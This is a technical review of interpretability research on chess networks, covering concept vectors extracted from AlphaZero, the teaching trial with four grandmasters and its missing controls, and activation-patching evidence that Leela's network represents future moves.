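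A layer with just two activations is enough to show how this works. Suppose that after the first move the activations are (3, 1) in the chosen line and (1, 2) in the rejected one, and that after the second move they are (2, 1.5) and (1, 1). Suppose also that the chosen line has to win each comparison by at least 1. Subtracting the rejected activations from the chosen ones gives two conditions on $v = (v_1, v_2)$:

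$$2v_1 - v_2 \ge 1, \qquad v_1 + 0.5\,v_2 \ge 1$$

The solution with the smallest sum of absolute values is (1, 0), whose sum is 1. With this vector, the chosen line scores 3 against 1 after the first move and 2 against 1 after the second. The vector (0.8, 0.4) also meets both conditions, but its sum is 1.2. Minimizing the vector's ordinary length would instead favor (0.8, 0.4), which has a length of 0.89, over (1, 0), which has a length of 1. Minimizing the sum of absolute values sets the second entry to zero, so the concept depends only on the first activation.

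The published formula does not include the margin of 1 used in this example. It requires only that the chosen line score at least as high as the others, and a vector of zeros meets that requirement by giving every position a score of 0. No vector is smaller, so a program that solved the printed minimization problem exactly would return zeros. Schut and colleagues must have ruled this out somehow, but they state no margin or other rule for it in the article or the preprint's appendix. The appendix names only the software they used, a general-purpose package called CVXPY. A margin is the usual remedy. Its size would not affect the concept, because doubling the margin doubles every entry of the vector without changing its direction.

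More importantly, the constraints are easy to satisfy. Suppose the chosen line is ten moves long and one rejected line branches off at each of its first five positions. This gives at most 10 + 9 + 8 + 7 + 6 = 40 comparisons. Layer 19, one of the two layers where the researchers looked for concepts, has 16,384 activations. With that many entries, some vector will almost always meet all 40 conditions, and minimizing the sum of the entries' absolute values never requires more than 40 nonzero entries. Finding a vector for one position is therefore no evidence of a concept. Schut and colleagues expected some or many of their vectors to fit only a single position, so the evidence has to come from other positions.

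### Does the method find concepts that are known to be there?

Schut and colleagues first tried the method on labelled concepts. They used the presence of particular types of piece, Stockfish's evaluation terms, the themes of the Strategic Test Suite and various openings. For each concept, they had positions with and without it, and they measured how often the resulting vector satisfied the constraints.

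At layer 19, about 99% of the constraints held for the piece concepts and about 76% for the Stockfish terms. A random vector would satisfy 50% on average, because whenever a vector fails a constraint, the opposite vector satisfies it. The result for pieces is less impressive than it looks, since the network receives the location of every piece as input. The result for Stockfish terms is about halfway between chance and a perfect score, and McGrath and colleagues also found some of those terms hard to predict with probes.

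The researchers also amplified concepts by pushing the network's activations further in the direction of a concept vector, and measured how this affected its puzzle-solving. Like patching and ablation, this tests whether the network's moves depend on the vector. From all their work with labelled concepts, Schut and colleagues conclude that the method finds high-quality vectors with little data.

This conclusion applies only partly to the new concepts. People have already sorted a set of positions for each labelled concept, whereas a new vector starts from one position and the search's preferences. In her doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025), Schut treats checking that a concept influences a model's behaviour as a separate stage, after locating the concept and before translating it into human terms. The main PNAS article describes no amplification of the new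 vectors.

Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, tried the comparison of chosen and rejected lines on a convolutional Leela network. Instead of computing a vector for each position, Poupart trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a long learned list. The autoencoder received the activations of the starting position together with those of a later position, which came from either the chosen line or a rejected one. Poupart divided the features into common ones, $c$, and differentiating ones, $d$, and added this penalty to the training:

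$$\lVert c^+ - c^-\rVert_1 + \lVert d^+ \odot d^-\rVert_1$$

The first term grows when the common features differ between the two lines. The second multiplies the differentiating features of the two lines entry by entry, so it grows when the same feature is active in both. Training should therefore move features the lines share into $c$ and features that differ between them into $d$.

If the features captured why the search prefers one line, a simple classifier should be able to use them to tell whether a position came from the chosen line. Poupart's classifier could barely do this. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its "chosen" labels that were right with the share of chosen positions it found, was 0.566 with the differentiating features, 0.537 with the common ones and 0.578 with both. Guessing would give 0.5 if chosen and other positions were equally common. Poupart also found features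 that looked meaningful, such as one that seems to respond to threats by rooks, but picked these examples by hand.

Poupart's low scores do not refute the AlphaZero study. The autoencoder processed one square at a time, and most squares are similar in both lines. Poupart also used a single classifier for every position, whereas Schut and colleagues expect different positions to involve different concepts. But Poupart raises a problem that affects both studies, which is that nobody knows how best to choose the rejected lines, for example how deep to follow them or how many moves they may share with the chosen line. The choice can determine what a vector represents. If the rejected line gives away a queen, the simplest vector may only track material, even if the chosen plan is subtle.

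### Can another network learn the concept?

Schut and colleagues call their first filter teachability. It requires prototypes, their term for positions that exemplify a vector. To find prototypes, they ran AlphaZero's search on further positions and kept those where the chosen line scored at least as high as a rejected line at every step.

In one prototype, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack a weakened black king on f8. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves the queen to c1 so White can regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. The plan is slow and eases the pressure on Black's king, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. The researchers describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies.

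A position can pass the prototype test by chance. If the comparisons were independent, a random vector would pass ten in about one of every 1,000 positions. But successive positions in a line share most of their pieces, so a vector that passes the first comparison will often pass the next few. The prototypes of one vector may therefore have little in common, which the filter is supposed to detect.

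The filter uses an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero as a student and the finished network as its teacher. The student should understand chess but not the concept. Schut and colleagues therefore measured how often the two networks gave their highest probability to the same move in a concept's prototypes, and chose the latest checkpoint that agreed with the teacher less than 20% of the time. They divided the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set, and trained the student to minimise

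$$\sum_{x} \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(x),\ \pi_{\text{student}}(x)\bigr)$$

Here $\pi(x)$ is a network's policy output for the training position $x$, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's move probabilities are from the teacher's, with zero meaning they are identical. The student receives only positions and the move probabilities of the teacher, a much stronger player, and not the concept vector. The researchers then counted how often student and teacher agreed on the best move in the test set.

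A weak player may improve by copying a strong one in any position. To control for this, the researchers trained another student on positions with meaningful plans, drawn at random from AlphaZero's games. They tested both students on prototypes and on random positions.

A student taken from training step 16,000 learned to solve unseen prototypes faster when it trained on other prototypes than when it trained on random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it reached a level that would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of AlphaZero's normal training.

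The student trained on prototypes also improved more on the random positions, even though the other student had trained on random positions. This is hard to explain if the prototypes teach one specific concept. They may be better training material in general. Training a student on the prototypes of one concept and testing it on those of another could separate the two explanations, but Schut and colleagues report no such comparison in the main article.

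The result is also limited because the student was weak. If its training run resembled the one Kramnik assessed, the student still had a lot of ordinary chess to learn at step 16,000. Its progress shows that the prototypes can teach a weak network, but it is little evidence that they contain anything strong players don't know.

The filter removed 97.6% of the vectors. Schut and colleagues attribute this to how they selected the student, which could agree with the teacher on at most 20% of moves, rather than to the student failing to learn the concepts. An untrained network would probably agree with the teacher on only a few percent of moves, so the limit can exclude a concept only if even the weakest checkpoint they considered agreed on more than 20%. If that happened, most of the rejected vectors had prototypes that were too easy, and the filter selected for difficult concepts at least as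 much as for teachable ones.

### How did the researchers measure novelty?

Schut and colleagues judged whether concepts were new by comparing how AlphaZero's network represents its own games and those of human grandmasters. They decided against judging novelty from descriptions of the concepts because any description uses existing words, which make a concept sound familiar, and because their method produces no descriptions.

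The researchers took 17,184 positions from each collection, recorded the activations at one layer, and stacked them as the rows of a matrix. The rank of the matrix is the number of independent directions in which the activations vary. If one activation were always twice another, for example, the pair would add only 1 to the rank. They treat the rank as an informal stand-in for the number of concepts.

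| Layer | Rank, human games | Rank, AlphaZero's games | Highest possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19 (last layer of the network's main body) | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23 (policy layer) | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

At layer 19, AlphaZero's games span 412 more directions than human games, a difference of about 5%. At layer 23, they span 227 more, or about 3.5%. Schut and colleagues searched for new concepts in these two layers because of these differences, and because they expected late layers to contain more complex concepts and have more influence on the choice of move.

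The ranks compare whole collections of games, so the researchers needed a second measure for individual vectors. They used singular value decomposition, a standard technique that finds a set of perpendicular directions, or basis vectors, that describe a collection of activations. It gave them one set for human games, $u_i^h$, and another for AlphaZero's games, $u_i^a$. The novelty score of a concept vector $v$ is

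$$\min_{\beta}\Bigl\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{h}\Bigr\rVert^2-\min_{\gamma}\Bigl\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{a}\Bigr\rVert^2$$

Each half measures how much of $v$ remains unexplained after the best reconstruction from $k$ basis vectors. For the vector (1, 0) from the earlier example and $k$ = 1, the human basis vector (0.6, 0.8) leaves an error of 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, and AlphaZero's basis vector (0.8, 0.6) leaves an error of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The novelty score is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, and a positive score means that AlphaZero's games describe the concept better than human games do.

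Schut and colleagues used the same $k$ on both sides, since AlphaZero's games would otherwise have had the advantage of more basis vectors. They calculated the score for a range of $k$ values and kept a concept only if every score was positive. This removed 27.1% of the vectors that had passed the teachability filter. Of every 1,000 vectors at the start, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

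### Are the concepts new, or only typical of AlphaZero?

Both novelty measures rely on AlphaZero's own activations. AlphaZero trained only on its own games, and networks tend to make finer distinctions among the kinds of input they trained on. Its activations could therefore vary in more directions for its own games than for human games, even if both sets of games contained the same ideas.

Schut and colleagues also argue that a greater variety of positions in AlphaZero's games does not explain the gap in the later layers. AlphaZero's games may be more varied, partly because they are longer than human games. But greater variety should also give them the higher rank at the input, and their input rank is slightly lower, 728 against 730 for human games.

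That something else could still be familiarity, which would affect the later layers but not the input. The input rank is also a poor measure of variety. Chess has 12 kinds of piece, counting each colour separately, and 64 squares, which gives 736 ways to place one piece after excluding the 32 illegal placements of a pawn on the first or last row. Both input ranks are just below 736, which suggests that both collections are near the maximum. Almost any large collection of games would include nearly all of these placements. The input rank hardly reflects how pieces occur together, such as which pawn structures go with which attacks, but the later layers respond to such combinations. AlphaZero's games could have much more varied combinations and still have the same input rank.

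A network trained on human games would provide a better control. If human games had the higher rank in that network, familiarity would probably explain the gap in AlphaZero. If AlphaZero's games still had the higher rank, the case for additional concepts would be much stronger. The variation in rank between random samples of human games also matters, because a gap of 5% means little if two such samples differ by 3%. Schut and colleagues report neither comparison in the main article.

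The novelty score has the same weakness and another one. The researchers derived every concept vector from positions in AlphaZero's games, so one would expect AlphaZero's basis vectors to reconstruct it somewhat better, whatever it represents. The score only has to be positive for every $k$, however small it is, so a concept could pass even if it came up very often in grandmaster games. A simple check would be to run the filter on vectors for familiar concepts, such as open files. About 73% of the candidate vectors passed, and if a similar share of the familiar ones did too, the filter would not be measuring novelty.

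Schut and colleagues also tried to work out what the surviving vectors mean. They drew a graph linking new concepts to labelled ones, weighted by how strongly two concepts are related and how often they occur together. One new concept is linked to White's advantage in space and to recapturing pieces. In one of its prototypes, AlphaZero moves a bishop to g5, where Black can drive it away by advancing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, a square it could have reached directly. The detour weakens the shelter of Black's king by drawing the pawn to h6, though it appears to waste time. In one continuation, White can now give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out better, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

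The Lichess blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* uses this example to question whether such moves reveal unknown concepts. Strong players know the idea of provoking a weakness. They may see it in this position and still reject it because they miss a critical move several turns later or misjudge which of several ideas matters most. In that case, AlphaZero's advantage would be more accurate calculation, since humans would already know the concept.

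Schut and colleagues accept part of this. They write that the concept's elements are known individually and that the novelty lies in how AlphaZero combines them, and they admit that it isn't obvious what the concept's prototypes have in common. In their support, one of the four grandmasters who later studied the puzzles called an idea "something new". Their definition of superhuman knowledge also includes new combinations of known ideas. But neither the ranks nor the novelty score can distinguish such a combination from a known idea that AlphaZero applies with deeper calculation.

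Other researchers cannot repeat the measurements on AlphaZero, but Schut and colleagues have published all the prototypes they showed to the grandmasters, so chess players can at least judge those positions. Anyone could also use Leela's networks to compare the ranks of human and self-play games.

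## Could grandmasters learn the extracted concepts?

After showing that an early AlphaZero checkpoint could learn from the prototypes, Schut and colleagues tried to teach the concepts to four of the world's strongest chess players. They chose players this strong because they suspected that only experts at the limits of human chess knowledge could learn something beyond it.

The preprint's acknowledgements name the four as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik also co-wrote the earlier study of human concepts in AlphaZero. Three of the four had Elo ratings between 2700 and 2800, and the other was rated between 2600 and 2700. Their individual results are anonymous.

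### The three phases

In Phase 1, each grandmaster received 12 or 16 puzzles, four for each of three or four concepts. A puzzle was a prototype without its solution. The grandmasters worked at home and had about two hours, or seven to ten minutes per puzzle. They wrote down the move they would play and their thoughts about the position.

In Phase 2, the grandmasters spent an hour on the same positions with AlphaZero's analysis, which showed its top line and some alternatives from a search of up to 10,000 simulations. In Phase 3, they had two hours to solve new puzzles from the same concepts. The researchers had randomly divided the puzzles between Phases 1 and 3.

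The grandmasters saw no concept vectors, descriptions of the concepts, or labels showing which concept a puzzle belonged to. They had to work out the common ideas from AlphaZero's lines alone. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move and the player's comments did not give incorrect reasoning for it.

The researchers designed the puzzles to be hard. As in the search for concepts, they kept only positions where AlphaZero and its slightly weaker checkpoint preferred different moves. They also removed positions with solutions known in chess theory and positions where AlphaZero's evaluation was unreliable. They did not require AlphaZero's move to be clearly better than the alternatives, because its evaluations are noisy and this rule would have left mostly tactical puzzles.

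### How much did the grandmasters improve?

All four grandmasters matched AlphaZero more often in Phase 3 than in Phase 1.

| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The preprint gives the fourth grandmaster's final score as 44%, or 7 of 16 puzzles. The published article counts only 15 puzzles in that player's Phase 3 but still lists the improvement as 6 percentage points, which is the figure for 16 puzzles. Neither version explains the missing puzzle, which hardly affects the total.

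If every puzzle were an independent trial and the teaching had no effect, chance would produce a gap this large two or three times in 100. Even on the generous assumption that the puzzles are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from about 4 to 40 percentage points.

The puzzle results are not independent, however, because each player attempted many puzzles. The first grandmaster accounts for 5 of the 11 additional correct answers, and that player's score could not have fallen because it started at zero. The other three went from 13 of 40 to 19 of 39, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in six. Leaving out the player who improved most is a harsh test, but it shows how much the total depends on one person. If each player were equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would improve one time in 16.

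Schut and colleagues also broke the results down by concept. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. They report a standard error of 0.12, which is too small to fit this breakdown. Since two concepts got worse, the eight that improved must have gained at least 13 puzzles in total to produce that average. That much variation between concepts makes the standard error at least 0.3, so the average is less than three standard errors above zero, rather than the roughly seven implied by the reported figure. The gain can still be statistically significant, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

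Schut and colleagues described their results more confidently in the 2023 preprint than in the 2025 article. In the preprint, they wrote that the results "show" an improvement in the grandmasters' ability to find AlphaZero's moves. In the article, they changed this to "suggest" and added that the study should only be seen as a proof of concept, but the abstract still describes the study as "showing" that such teaching is possible at the highest human level. "Show" is accurate for the improvement itself, since the scores did rise, but the claim that the grandmasters improved because they had learned the concepts needs the more cautious wording.

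### Bishop to g5 and queen to c1

The bishop detour that the Lichess post criticised was one of the Phase 1 puzzles. The solution is 9.Bg5 (White's ninth move puts a bishop on g5), but the grandmaster played 9.Be3, which develops the bishop to a good square straight away.

The detour makes a queen sacrifice possible. After the bishop has drawn Black's pawn to h6 and retreated to e3, Black castles, which puts the king behind the pawns on that side. The players exchange knights on d4, and White's queen takes the pawn that recaptured there. Black then moves a knight to g4, which opens a line for the bishop on g7 to attack the queen. White captures the knight with a pawn instead of moving the queen. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White's bishop takes that bishop. By the usual count, White has given up a queen worth nine points for a knight and a bishop worth six in total, and the sacrifice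 works only because Black's pawn is on h6.

After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster called 9.Bg5 "clever" but gave other reasons for it. With the pawn on h6, Black's plan of advancing another pawn to f5 works less well, and White's g-pawn has a target to attack. Both are familiar kinds of chess reasoning, and the Lichess post also gives the first. The queen sacrifice, which the researchers consider the potentially new part, does not occur in AlphaZero's main line. The comment therefore shows that the grandmaster understood why the move is good, but not that they learned anything new to human chess.

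On this concept, the grandmaster went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2 of 4. In one of the solved puzzles, White moves a bishop to b3 to tie a black rook to the defence of a pawn, then starts play on the other side of the board. In the other, Black moves a bishop to c6, which improves the bishop's position and discourages White from advancing the f-pawn. The researchers describe the concept as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, and using tactical weaknesses. This description fits many good moves, so it is hard to tell whether the grandmaster applied the concept or simply found two of them.

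Another puzzle was the position in which AlphaZero moves its queen to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board. The grandmaster instead captured on h5 with the rook and thought this was White's only way to equalize. But White's attack cannot break through there. The queen can go from c1 to c4, while a rook moves to e1, a bishop to a4 and a pawn to e5.

The advantage appears only 14 moves after the queen's retreat, counting both sides' moves. In AlphaZero's main line, White's bishop captures on c6 and Black's queen recaptures. White's knight then moves from c5 to b3, where it attacks a rook and opens the c-file so that White's rook on c2 attacks the queen. Black cannot easily save both pieces. A player could know the idea and still reject 37.Qc1 because they had not seen this far, as the Lichess post argued about the bishop detour. Schut and colleagues suggest that people in this position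 tend to continue the attack they have started, while AlphaZero changes plans more easily.

### What the grandmasters did not learn

The preprint also describes a concept that one grandmaster apparently failed to learn. It involves playing for space (control of more of the board) instead of trying to win back lost material.

In a Phase 1 puzzle, the grandmaster correctly pushed a pawn to g4. White is a pawn down, but Black's pieces are passive, so White can slowly advance on the kingside. The grandmaster understood this general plan but had not considered moving the queen to g2, one of AlphaZero's follow-up moves.

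In Phase 3, AlphaZero played a pawn to a4 in a position where White was again behind in material. The grandmaster rejected the move because Black could answer with a rook to c5 and try to keep the extra material. AlphaZero evaluated the rook as badly placed there and kept advancing the pawn, first to a5 and then to a6. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero gives space and active pieces a higher priority than people do, and that the concept may be inherently difficult or need more examples.

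The grandmasters' comments range from surprise to recognition. In one opening puzzle, Black develops a bishop to b4 and soon exchanges it for a knight. A grandmaster called this "something new" because they would have expected the bishop to go to d6. Another comment was that a pawn advance in front of White's own king was "not natural". But in a different puzzle, a grandmaster had wanted to sacrifice a bishop, which leads only to a draw. AlphaZero instead protected a pawn by playing f3, and the grandmaster judged this move to be "technically strong but again within [the] human perspective".

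Such comments are useful evidence of novelty, since these players know what strong humans normally consider. But they made the comments after seeing AlphaZero's solution and knew where it came from. A blind comparison, in which they judged solutions from both AlphaZero and other grandmasters without knowing the source, would be more convincing.

### Which controls are missing?

The study had no comparison group. The grandmasters might have improved after seeing any surprising AlphaZero moves, because these could have encouraged them to consider quiet or unusual moves in Phase 3. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possible priming effect in the published article, but respond that top players already search routinely for such ideas and are probably harder to prime than weaker players. That is plausible, but the study has no data to test it.

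The most important missing control is a group that studies equally difficult AlphaZero positions chosen without concept vectors. If this group improved just as much, the gains would come from studying AlphaZero's play in general. The researchers could have chosen these positions with a random vector, as they did for the control positions in one version of their teaching test for networks.

Even with only four players, the researchers could have taught each player some of the concepts and tested them on both those and the concepts they weren't taught. A larger gain on the taught concepts would be evidence that the players had learned something specific to those concepts.

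*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) uses a design that could be adapted to this question. It teaches two basic chess tactics, forks and pins. All learners see the best moves, but some get no explanation, some get a placebo explanation and some get one they can use. For grandmasters, the placebo could be a random group of positions presented as examples of one concept.

Matching the difficulty of Phases 1 and 3 would settle whether the later puzzles were easier. The random split prevents deliberate bias, but with four puzzles per concept in each phase, luck can make a large difference. Suppose a grandmaster can already solve two of a concept's eight puzzles. A random split will put both in Phase 3 about 21% of the time. The score will then rise from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4 without any learning, which is the result for the concept with the bishop on g5. To remove this effect, researchers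 could have several players study the same concept and give half of them the two sets of puzzles in the opposite order.

Neither version of the study reports a delayed test, which would show whether the grandmasters retained what they had learned. Someone who has just spent an hour with AlphaZero's lines may try to guess what AlphaZero would play, then return to old habits within a week. Retesting the grandmasters after several months, ideally with puzzles mixed among ordinary positions, would distinguish a lasting change from a temporary one.

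The scoring also needs checking, because a grandmaster can play a good move that differs from AlphaZero's. In one theoretically drawn puzzle, AlphaZero forced a draw by pushing a pawn to g4. A grandmaster called this "practically definitely a wrong move", arguing that other moves carried no risk and gave a human opponent chances to go wrong. In another drawn position, AlphaZero moved a rook to d1, but Schut and colleagues admit that many other moves were equally viable, so learning to match AlphaZero in positions like these would not make anyone a better player.

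The difficulty filter makes this problem worse. The weaker checkpoint preferred a different move in every puzzle, so it would score close to zero on agreement with the final network, although it is only 75 Elo points weaker. A strong engine could instead measure how much each move reduces the player's expected score. If the grandmasters' moves lost less in Phase 3 than in Phase 1, the grandmasters had learned to play better and not only to imitate AlphaZero.

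The strict scoring may also have hidden some learning. The researchers noticed that in Phase 3 grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but then chose another. They suggest that the players had learned the concept but fallen back on familiar strategies. To test this, the researchers would have to count how often the players also did this in Phase 1.

Schut and colleagues list several other limitations. The puzzles varied in difficulty, some concepts may be harder to teach than others, and a concept that a network can learn may not suit a person. The players had limited time and could not ask AlphaZero why it had rejected their own moves. The researchers call for a larger study but warn that weaker players may need a different teaching method. They have not released the individual answers, for privacy reasons, so others cannot rescore them by move quality.

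### Players also learn from engines without concept vectors

Go offers much larger datasets. In 2016 AlphaGo, a predecessor of AlphaZero, beat the top professional Lee Sedol, and programs of similar strength soon became available to everyone. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) used a strong Go program to estimate the quality of more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. After the arrival of superhuman programs, professionals made better moves and more often played previously unrecorded ones. These new moves also became more closely associated with good decisions.

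The timing alone does not prove that the programs caused the improvement, but a natural experiment supports this explanation. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a study of Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs. They did not improve significantly, while players with access improved. The grandmaster study lacks this kind of control.

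Human play has also become more like that of the programs. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that, over 300 years of Go games, human moves matched the choices of an AlphaGo-style program more and more often, with a steep rise from 2017. Some of the change in human play began years before AlphaGo. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly different parts of the board depended on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This measure was fairly stable until 2007, rose from 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019 and then stayed above its earlier level. The rise began when the first good Go programs based on Monte Carlo tree search appeared.

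In chess the evidence is weaker. Bilalić and colleagues compared 11.6 million moves from 1985 to 2021 with those a modern version of Stockfish would choose. Their sample included the games of each year's 20 highest-rated players. The best players improved over the decades, but neural-network engines brought no measurable further gain, and the quality of play fell in 2020 and 2021. The researchers suggest that the pandemic and a shift towards faster games may have contributed.

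Go professionals probably had more to learn from the new programs than chess players did. The best Go programs before AlphaGo were far weaker than top humans, so AlphaGo and its successors gave professionals their first stronger opponent. Chess players had already been training with superhuman engines for more than a decade, and Bilalić and colleagues estimate that the neural-network engines were less than 30 Elo points stronger than those.

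Chess players can adopt AlphaZero's ideas without playing measurably better. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said in 2019 that AlphaZero had influenced him and that he had become "a very different player in terms of style". He began to sacrifice material more often for long-term activity, and from July 2018 to October 2020 he played 125 games without a loss. Yet his moves in 2018 and 2019 were slightly less accurate than at his peak in the early 2010s. By 2019, DeepMind had released about 200 of AlphaZero's games, and a book of analysis appeared that January. Readers of such analyses had already noticed, without looking inside the network, that AlphaZero often advances the pawns at the edges of the board.

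### What do the vectors add?

The grandmasters studied positions and lines of play, which any chess player can get from an engine. The vectors only determined which positions they saw and how these were grouped. A vector could still be useful if it collected positions sharing an idea that people would not notice by studying games one at a time. Players might then learn in a few hours what would otherwise take months. Showing this would require evidence that players learn more from puzzles chosen with vectors than from equally hard puzzles chosen without them, and nobody has made this comparison with people.

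Language models may offer another way to teach these concepts. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that models can now explain their actions in English. A good explanation might convey a concept faster than a set of unlabelled puzzles. But AlphaZero produces no text, so a different program would have to write the explanation, which might be unrelated to why AlphaZero chose the move.

Nobody appears to have published a replication or a larger trial by December 2026. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, published in August 2026, still relies on the original four grandmasters for its chess example. A new trial would not need access to AlphaZero, because the study's puzzles are public and Leela or Stockfish could supply comparison positions and evaluate the players' moves.

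## Does Leela's network represent future moves?

Even without external search, Leela's network solves many puzzles in which the first move, such as a sacrifice that leads to checkmate, makes sense only because of a later one. The network might do this with stored patterns alone, or it might compute some of the moves that will follow.

Jenner and colleagues found the first evidence of look-ahead inside a strong chess network. They released their study in June 2024, and a revised version appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, later that year. They use "look-ahead" to mean that the network represents a particular move it is likely to make later and uses this representation to choose its current move. McGrath and colleagues' probe for mate threats in AlphaZero did not test for this.

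In *38.3 – Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, a podcast interview (Filan, 2024), Jenner said the team would ideally have found a search tree inside the network, with several lines of play branching from the current position. They settled for this broader definition because it was what they could show. All the published experiments follow a single line, the principal variation. Jenner and colleagues first called their findings "an existence proof" of learned look-ahead and later "clear evidence", but they did not claim in either version that Leela looks ahead in every position.

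One of the paper's puzzles illustrates the experiments. White moves a knight to g6, giving check to the black king on h8. Black's only reply is to capture the knight with the pawn on h7. This opens the h-file, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4 with checkmate. The target square is g6 for the first two moves and h4 for the third. If Leela looks ahead, its activations should contain some information about the rook's move to h4 before the knight has moved.

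### Choosing the puzzles

The puzzles came from Lichess, which generates them automatically from games between people. In each one, only one move keeps the player's advantage, and Lichess supplies the principal variation. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles whose principal variation was at least three moves long.

On ordinary tactical puzzles, Jenner and colleagues got noisy results and often small effects, probably because a network can solve many such puzzles by matching patterns. They therefore brought in a much weaker network, Little Demon 2, which is a convolutional version of Leela with 390,000 parameters. The network they were studying is about 280 times larger. A puzzle had to meet three conditions:

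- The weak network gives no more than 10% probability to any of the player's moves in the principal variation.
- Leela gives at least 50% to every one of those moves.
- The weak network gives at least 50% to the opponent's reply.

About 22,500 puzzles passed, or 2.5% of the total. Most of the others failed because the weak network found them too easy.

The experimenters needed Leela to solve the puzzles so they would know which future move to look for. If Leela gets a puzzle wrong, it may be looking ahead along any of many wrong lines. They needed the opponent's reply to be obvious for the same reason, since the 3rd move would otherwise depend on that reply.

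Lichess rates its puzzles by how often people solve them, but the researchers used the weak network to pick hard ones because people and networks may find different things difficult. This filter also works in areas where nobody has collected human ratings. The puzzles that remain are, in effect, those on which Leela does better than the weak network.

The weak network is easy to outperform, however. In the example, it must give no more than 10% to the knight move and, once the pawn has captured, no more than 10% to the rook move, even though that is immediate checkmate. A network can do better just by recognising more patterns, so the filter removes the easiest puzzles but can't guarantee that the rest require look-ahead.

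Jenner and colleagues set the percentages by inspecting a few puzzles and did not adjust them to improve their results, but they introduced the filter after ordinary puzzles had given unclear results. Filtering is reasonable in a study of whether look-ahead ever happens, but it makes the effect sizes weak evidence of how common look-ahead is.

### Finding small changes with large consequences

Activation patching pairs each position with a second one. When the researchers used an unrelated puzzle as the second position, many parts of the network appeared important, which told them little about look-ahead. Making small changes to the original position by hand worked much better, as long as the changes affected the best move in a way that was not obvious. The researchers then automated the search for such changes, again with the help of the weak network.

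For each puzzle, a program tries every way of adding one pawn to an empty square, removing one pawn, or moving one other piece to an empty square. Removing illegal positions leaves a few hundred candidates. The program keeps a candidate only if Leela's probability for the original best move falls below 10% and the weak network's log odds for that move fall by no more than 0.2, roughly a drop from 10% to 8%. Changes that lower the weak network's log odds further tend to spoil the move in an obvious way, for example by placing an enemy pawn where it attacks the move's target square.

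The program also rejects changes that make the position much better for the player, such as leaving an enemy queen where the player can take it, because Leela might then choose a different move only because a better one has appeared. Among the remaining candidates, the program picks the one that changes the weak network's move probabilities least overall.

In the example, the program chose a change on h6, presumably an added pawn, since a pawn there would block the check from the rook on h4 to the king on h8. The knight sacrifice then loses a piece for nothing. The weak network's output hardly changes, because it gave the sacrifice little probability even before the change.

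These rules also give a scale for the patching results. Switching to the altered position lowers the correct move's probability from at least 50% to below 10%, so its log odds fall by at least 2.2. The patching experiment measures how much the log odds fall when only one square's activations are replaced.

### Overwriting one square at a time

The board's 64 squares and Leela's 15 layers give 960 possible patches for each puzzle. In the example, the square with the largest effect is h6 in the early layers, h4 in the middle layers, and g6 in the late layers.

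The effects on h6 and g6 are expected, because the two positions differ only on h6 and the knight move's score depends directly on g6. But the network's design doesn't require h4 to matter, and that square stays empty until the rook moves there.

The same pattern holds on average across all the puzzles. In layer 10, patching the 3rd move's target square lowers the log odds of the correct move by 1.88, enough to reduce its probability from 50% to 13%. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect in each puzzle among all the squares other than the altered one and the target squares of the 1st and 3rd moves, then averaged these effects across puzzles. Taking the largest of about 61 effects favours the other squares, but the average was still only 0.55, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 37%.

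With so many puzzles, the margin of error on the 1.88 is only 0.04. This margin covers random variation but not any bias in how the puzzles and alterations were chosen. The 1.88 is also an average, and the effect varies widely between puzzles. Jenner told Filan that some puzzles show almost none, even after all the filtering. The team looked at some of these by hand and could often think of an explanation, but Jenner conceded that this might not convince readers.

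The target square of the opponent's move shows no similar effect of its own. Jenner and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The replies in these puzzles are mostly obvious, so the network may not need to store much about them. Alternatively, patching may suppress the opponent's best reply, which would not make the player's own move any worse. They also noticed one attention head that seems to follow the opponent's likely moves, but they did not test this experimentally. They do not know why Leela appears to store information about a move mainly on its target square rather than its source square.

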